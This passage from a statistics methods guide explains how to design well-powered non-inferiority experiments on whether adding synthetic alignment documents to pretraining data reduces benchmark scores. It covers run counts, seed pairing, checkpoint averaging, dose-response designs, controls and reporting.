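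They would also have to tune the baseline equally, because extra tuning might improve any corpus, including one without alignment documents. If only the changed arm gets ten attempts, its recovery could come from the search for better mixtures, even if the alignment documents still lower the best score a developer can reach. If both arms get the same number of attempts, the remaining difference estimates the capability loss after retuning. The compute used for the extra search is also part of the alignment tax.

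After retuning the data mixture, the researchers would need to measure safety again, since the new mixture could restore PIQA scores by weakening the effect of the alignment documents. Retuning is also less likely to help when a filter has removed nearly all the text about a harmless neighbouring subject, because the model can't learn facts that none of the remaining documents contain, whatever their proportions.

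## How can a study on a small budget support the claim?

A developer who cannot afford to train several large models can train a smaller one many times. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether putting each document's web address before its text speeds up learning. Training one of their 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens took 1,536 hours on an H100. Twelve such runs would take about 18,400 hours, slightly less than the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues give for a single run at 6.9 billion parameters. The compute for one large model is therefore enough for a complete non-inferiority test at a smaller size.

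### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants synthetic documents about AI behavior to make up 1% of the pretraining tokens. Before training, the developer chooses ten benchmarks, takes their average score as the main measure, and sets a non-inferiority margin of 1 point. The test will use a 5% significance level and should have 80% power.

The developer also has to assume a value for σ, the standard deviation of the average score across runs, and chooses 0.6 points. This is fairly cautious, since the ten 7-billion-parameter runs of Madaan and colleagues implied a σ of about 0.2 for an average of seven benchmarks, but smaller models can vary more.

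If σ were known exactly, the number of runs per arm would be

k = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ²/(m − δ)²,

where m is the margin and δ is the true drop. With σ at 0.6, a margin of 1 point and no true drop, this gives 4.4, so five runs per arm would be enough. But the developer will estimate σ from the same runs and therefore needs a t-test. With six runs per arm, this replaces 1.645 with 1.81 and gives 85% power. With five, the power is 78%, just short of the target.

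The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of runs needed for at least 80% power.

| Assumption | Runs per arm | H100 hours for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6, margin 1 point, no true drop | 6 | 18,400 |
| σ = 1 | 14 | 43,000 |
| Margin 0.5 points | 19 | 58,400 |
| True drop of 0.3 points | 10 | 30,700 |

Optimistic planning assumptions can leave the study underpowered. With six models per arm, the power is only 49% if σ turns out to be 1 point. If instead the documents lower the score by 0.3 points, the power is 59%.

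The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. If runs fail at the 4% rate seen in van der Wal and colleagues' fifty small runs, a set of twelve has a 39% chance of including at least one failure. The plan could be to replace any run whose training loss jumps by more than a stated amount, provided the same rule applies to both arms. The paper should still report how many runs failed in each arm, because the added documents might make training less stable. The developer should not keep adding runs until the test succeeds, because each extra test is another chance of a false claim.

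### From scores to a conclusion

Here are invented results for the twelve runs, each with its own seed.

| Arm | Scores of the six runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.1, 54.3, 55.6, 54.8, 54.0, 55.0 | 54.8 | 0.58 |
| Documents added | 54.9, 53.8, 55.3, 54.4, 55.0, 54.2 | 54.6 | 0.56 |

The changed arm scored 0.2 points lower. Combining the two standard deviations gives 0.57, so the standard error of the difference is 0.57 × √(2/6), or 0.33. The 90% interval is −0.2 ± 1.81 × 0.33, which runs from −0.8 to +0.4. Its lower end is above −1, so the developer can claim non-inferiority.

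The results support only the claim that, in 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens, making these documents 1% of the corpus lowered the average score on these ten benchmarks by less than 1 point. The claim doesn't cover larger models or individual benchmarks. On a benchmark where σ is 0.9, the interval would extend about 0.9 points on either side of the observed difference, so it could easily include a drop of more than a point.

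If the changed arm had averaged 54.3 with the same spread, the interval would have run from −1.1 to +0.1. The developer should then report the interval without claiming non-inferiority, even though the drop would not be statistically significant.

One run per arm could have been misleading. A developer who had trained only the third baseline model and the second changed model would have reported a drop of 1.8 points. With only the fifth baseline model and the third changed model, the developer would have reported a gain of 1.3 points.

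This calculation treats the benchmark questions as fixed. To generalise to similar questions, the analyst must also include question-sampling error. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests repeatedly resampling the test questions for each seed, then pooling all the scores into one interval. That interval describes how well a single new model might score, so it is wider than necessary for the average of six models. To compare recipes, the analyst can resample both the runs and the questions and recalculate the average difference each time.

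### Many small runs and one large pair

Smaller models reduce the compute needed even further. One of Gao and colleagues' runs at 600 million parameters took 776 hours, so twelve would take about 9,300. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) used an even smaller model, with 170 million parameters. After choosing the best settings for a new training penalty, the researchers repeated the comparison with ten seeds. The average gain was only 0.41 points, but it was statistically significant, which a single pair of runs could not have shown.

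Small runs do not establish whether the effect changes with model size. Adding one pair of large models gives a rough check. If σ is 0.3 at the larger size, the 90% interval from one pair extends 0.7 points on either side. That is precise enough to detect growth in the drop from 0.2 points to 3, but not from 0.2 to 0.8. The non-inferiority claim should therefore cover only the small models, with the large pair as supporting evidence.

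### Sharing seeds between arms

The developer can also give both arms the same seeds, so that each baseline model has a partner with the same initial parameters and document order. If the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/k.

If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, about four pairs would give 80% power in the worked design, compared with six runs per arm without pairing. Bouthillier and colleagues strongly recommend this kind of pairing, but their explanation overstates its benefit because it adds the standard deviations of independent arms instead of their variances.

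The saving from pairing seeds depends entirely on the correlation between the paired scores. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports that shared seeds made comparisons more precise in an economic simulation, and that this happens only when the paired outcomes are positively correlated. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* warns that the same seed may have very different effects under two methods. If there is no correlation, pairing would slightly reduce power, from 85% to 79% in the worked design, because six differences give a less reliable estimate of the noise than twelve separate scores.

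The most relevant evidence for language models comes from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They tested a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary pretraining. For one corpus, they trained three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models, and the two models in each pair differed only in whether they received the warm-up. The baselines' average scores on ten benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains from the warm-up were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The standard deviation of the gains is about 0.12 points, compared with the roughly 0.35 that the spread of the two arms would suggest if scores within pairs were uncorrelated.

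This is encouraging, but three pairs are very weak evidence. The implied correlation is about 0.9, and three pairs of unrelated scores would have a correlation that high about one time in seven. There is also reason to expect a lower correlation, because tiny changes at the start of training can make two runs diverge. A developer should choose the paired or unpaired test before seeing the scores, and should plan for a low correlation unless a pilot provides evidence of a higher one.

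If a filter deletes a document before the software packs the text into fixed-length sequences, every later document moves, which disrupts the document order the arms are meant to share. The developer can keep the arms aligned by packing the baseline corpus first and then swapping whole sequences, which leaves the others in place.

### Branching from one checkpoint

If the data change is made in a late stage such as midtraining, all the runs can share the earlier training. Suppose the developer trains one 1.6-billion-parameter model for 90% of its tokens, then finishes it twelve times, six times with each version of the data. By Gao and colleagues' figures, this takes about 3,200 H100 hours, roughly a sixth of the compute needed for twelve separate runs.

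The noise is probably lower too. Gao and colleagues continued training one such checkpoint three times on different data, and the ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Individual benchmarks varied by up to 0.9 points. Three runs give a very rough estimate, so the true standard deviation of the average could plausibly be as high as 0.6 points.

Branching both arms from a shared model limits the claim to adding the documents late in pretraining. The result might also be specific to that shared model, since another model trained with the same recipe might respond differently. Training two or three shared models and branching both arms from each would test this.

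Gao and colleagues trained one model per experiment and cite the 0.1 figure as evidence that the variance should be low. But their method put web addresses in front of documents during the first 90% of training, which the three branches shared. The figure therefore leaves out much of the variation that could have affected their main result, a gain of 1 point.

### Averaging late checkpoints

A study can reduce noise without extra training by averaging scores from several late checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for models with 60 million and 1 billion parameters, the small models' decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. If checkpoint noise made up half the variance between runs in the worked design and averaging removed all of it, the design would need four runs per arm instead of six.

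Yamaguchi and colleagues show that results from a single checkpoint can be misleading. For 12 combinations of corpus and model size, they compared the effect of the bracket warm-up at the final checkpoint with its average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. On general benchmarks, the two estimates differed by about half a point. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, the two estimates had opposite signs for half of the 12 combinations. In one case, the effect was a gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but a loss of 0.3 points on average.

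But an average over half of training reflects partly trained models as well as the finished one. If the developer adds documents during midtraining, earlier checkpoints would dilute any effect of those documents. It is safer to average checkpoints near the end of training, after the model has seen the changed data.

Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain "stable" when its average exceeds its standard deviation across a run's checkpoints. This shows the gain persisted during that run, but another seed could give a different result.

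### Continuous measures

A study can reduce noise without more training by using the model's probabilities to score its answers. For questions that a model answers with a single token, Miller shows that scoring by the probability of the correct token, instead of checking one sampled answer, eliminates the noise from sampling. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance of a single model's score by two thirds.

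For base models, measuring bits per byte may give the larger gain. Heineman and colleagues report that using it raised the signal-to-noise ratio of a 30-benchmark average from 10.0 to 31.5. The number of runs needed falls with the square of this ratio. If the margin were the same share of the spread between corpora on both measures, the developer would need roughly a tenth as many runs, before correcting for a small sample. This also assumes that the noise between seeds falls as much as the noise between checkpoints, which is what Heineman and colleagues measured.

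The developer then has to declare the margin in bits per byte, which is hard to interpret. They can compare baseline models of several sizes to see how much bits per byte usually rises when accuracy drops by 1 point, but the data change might alter that relationship.

### Borrowing a variance estimate

Heineman and colleagues released their twenty 1-billion-parameter models and the benchmark scores. A developer can use these to estimate σ for a chosen set of benchmarks before training anything.

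In the worked design, knowing σ would only reduce the number of runs per arm from six to five. Borrowing an estimate of σ helps more when a study has one run per arm. The study then has 80% power to show non-inferiority if the margin is at least 3.5σ, which is 2.1 points when σ is 0.6 and about 1.1 points when σ is 0.3.

A second baseline run provides a rough check on whether the developer's training is noisier than that of the public models. If the borrowed σ is accurate, the two baselines should differ by more than 2.8σ only 5% of the time, so a larger difference means the borrowed σ is probably too small.

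One can also estimate checkpoint noise from a single run, but this takes more checkpoints than Heineman and colleagues' results suggest. They found that 20 checkpoints usually gave a standard deviation within 20% of the true value, but they calculated that "true value" from 30 checkpoints that included those 20, which makes the agreement look better than it is. With 20 independent and normally distributed scores, the estimate would be that close only about 78% of the time.

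### Training with several doses

Instead of comparing 0% with the intended 1%, the developer could train some models with 2% or 4% of the added documents. If the cost rises in a straight line, every run then helps estimate the same slope:

score = a + b × dose + noise

variance of b = σ²/Σ(dose − average dose)².

If the dose is in percentage points, b is the estimated effect at a dose of 1%. Spreading the doses farther apart increases the sum in the denominator, which makes the estimate more precise. The table compares four ways of using twelve runs when σ is 0.6.

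| Runs at 0%, 1%, 2% and 4% | Standard error of the effect at 1% | Can it test the straight line? |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0.35 points | No |
| 6, 0, 0, 6 | 0.09 | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 4, 2, 2, 4 | 0.10 | Yes |

Moving the six changed runs from 1% to 4% cuts the standard error to a quarter. Getting the same reduction at the original doses would take sixteen times as many runs. But with only two doses, a straight line always fits perfectly, so the developer could not tell whether the relationship is actually linear.

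The table below shows three curves that all reach a drop of 2 points at a dose of 4%.

| Shape | Drop at 1% | Drop at 2% | Drop at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 points | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Harm comes early, then levels off | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harm accelerates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A developer can therefore infer little about the drop at 1% from a visible drop at 4% without knowing something about the curve. If adding documents never reduces the harm, the drop at 1% is at most the 2 points seen at 4%. If each additional document also does at least as much harm as the one before, the drop at 1% is at most a quarter of that, or 0.5 points. If the harm levels off, the drop can be larger than 0.5 points. A result that rules out a 1-point drop at 4% also rules it out at 1%, as long as adding documents never reduces the harm.

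Runs at the middle doses can reveal a curve, but a few runs can easily miss one. With four runs at each end of the dose range and two at 1%, the departure from a straight line at 1% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the harm levels off as in the table, the departure is 1.1 points, and a test of those runs would miss it about half the time. So the developer should also report the direct comparison between 0% and 1%, which doesn't assume a straight line.

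Existing results give some reason to doubt that harm grows in proportion to the dose. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced text with code, world knowledge performance fell by 31% at 75% code. A straight line from zero to that point predicts a drop of about 10% at 25% code, but they observed a drop of 3.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but harm seems to accelerate as the share of code grows.

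This method suits added documents better than filters, because a developer can add four times the intended amount of synthetic text but cannot remove more than all of the documents on a subject. Removing a random quarter or half of the flagged documents would show how the effect changes with the amount removed, but it would not make the estimate at full removal much more precise. Varying the classifier's threshold gives results that are harder to interpret, because a broader filter removes different kinds of text as well as more text.

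### Two controls

Comparing two runs of the baseline shows how much scores can differ when the data recipe stays the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares this to measuring the same object twice to check a ruler's precision. The worked design already includes this control because it has six baseline runs. In the invented results, two models trained on the same recipe differed by as much as 1.6 points.

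A placebo change is also useful, such as adding unrelated synthetic text or replacing random documents instead of flagged ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a control whose warm-up used ordinary text instead of brackets. Its average score differed from the baseline's by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at three model sizes, so the extra training steps alone had little effect.

The study also needs to test a change known to cause harm, to show that its benchmarks can detect a capability loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues found an example by accident when a warm-up task that involved removing duplicates from lists of numbers lowered the average score by 9 points in one set of 3-billion-parameter models. A 9-point drop shows that the benchmarks can detect a large loss, but it is little evidence that the study could detect a 1-point drop.

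A better control would cause a loss close to the margin, and training on less data can do this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 after 240 billion tokens and 55.7 after 160 billion, so cutting the data by a third lowered the score by about a point, although there was only one run at each length. In the worked design, six baseline runs with a third less data would have an 85% chance of showing a drop of that size, and three would have about a 68% chance.

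The shorter runs each need a complete learning-rate schedule, which gradually reduces the size of the parameter updates. An intermediate checkpoint from a longer run would score lower than a model scheduled to end at that point, making the benchmarks seem more sensitive than they are. If shorter training does not lower the score on a benchmark, a null result there is weak evidence that the data change caused no loss.

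### What to report

Singh's five-line standard covers the margin, the test and the individual answers. For a claim about pretraining data, readers also need:

- the exact data change, including what replaced any removed text
- the model size, the number of tokens and the training stage to which the claim applies
- the number of runs per arm, what the seed changed, and any runs that failed or that the researchers replaced
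- the score of every run on every benchmark, with an interval for each difference
- the source of σ, if the researchers borrowed it
- the results of the controls, and training curves for all arms.

Researchers who can repeat only one comparison should repeat the one their conclusions rely on most. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat their whole experiment, so they used their extra seeds on the combination of corpus and model size that was most important to their conclusions.

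A study that can afford only one run per arm can still describe its evidence honestly. With ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each and 15% disagreement, it might say:

> We trained one model on each data recipe. The model trained on the changed data scored 0.4 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +0.4 for the difference between these two models. Public repeat runs of similar models suggest a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between runs. If our runs vary by the same amount, the interval for the difference between the recipes is −1.5 to +0.7. We therefore cannot rule out a capability loss of 1 point.

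In the abstract, where there is less room, the authors could write "0.4 points lower in a single pair of runs" instead of "no capability loss".
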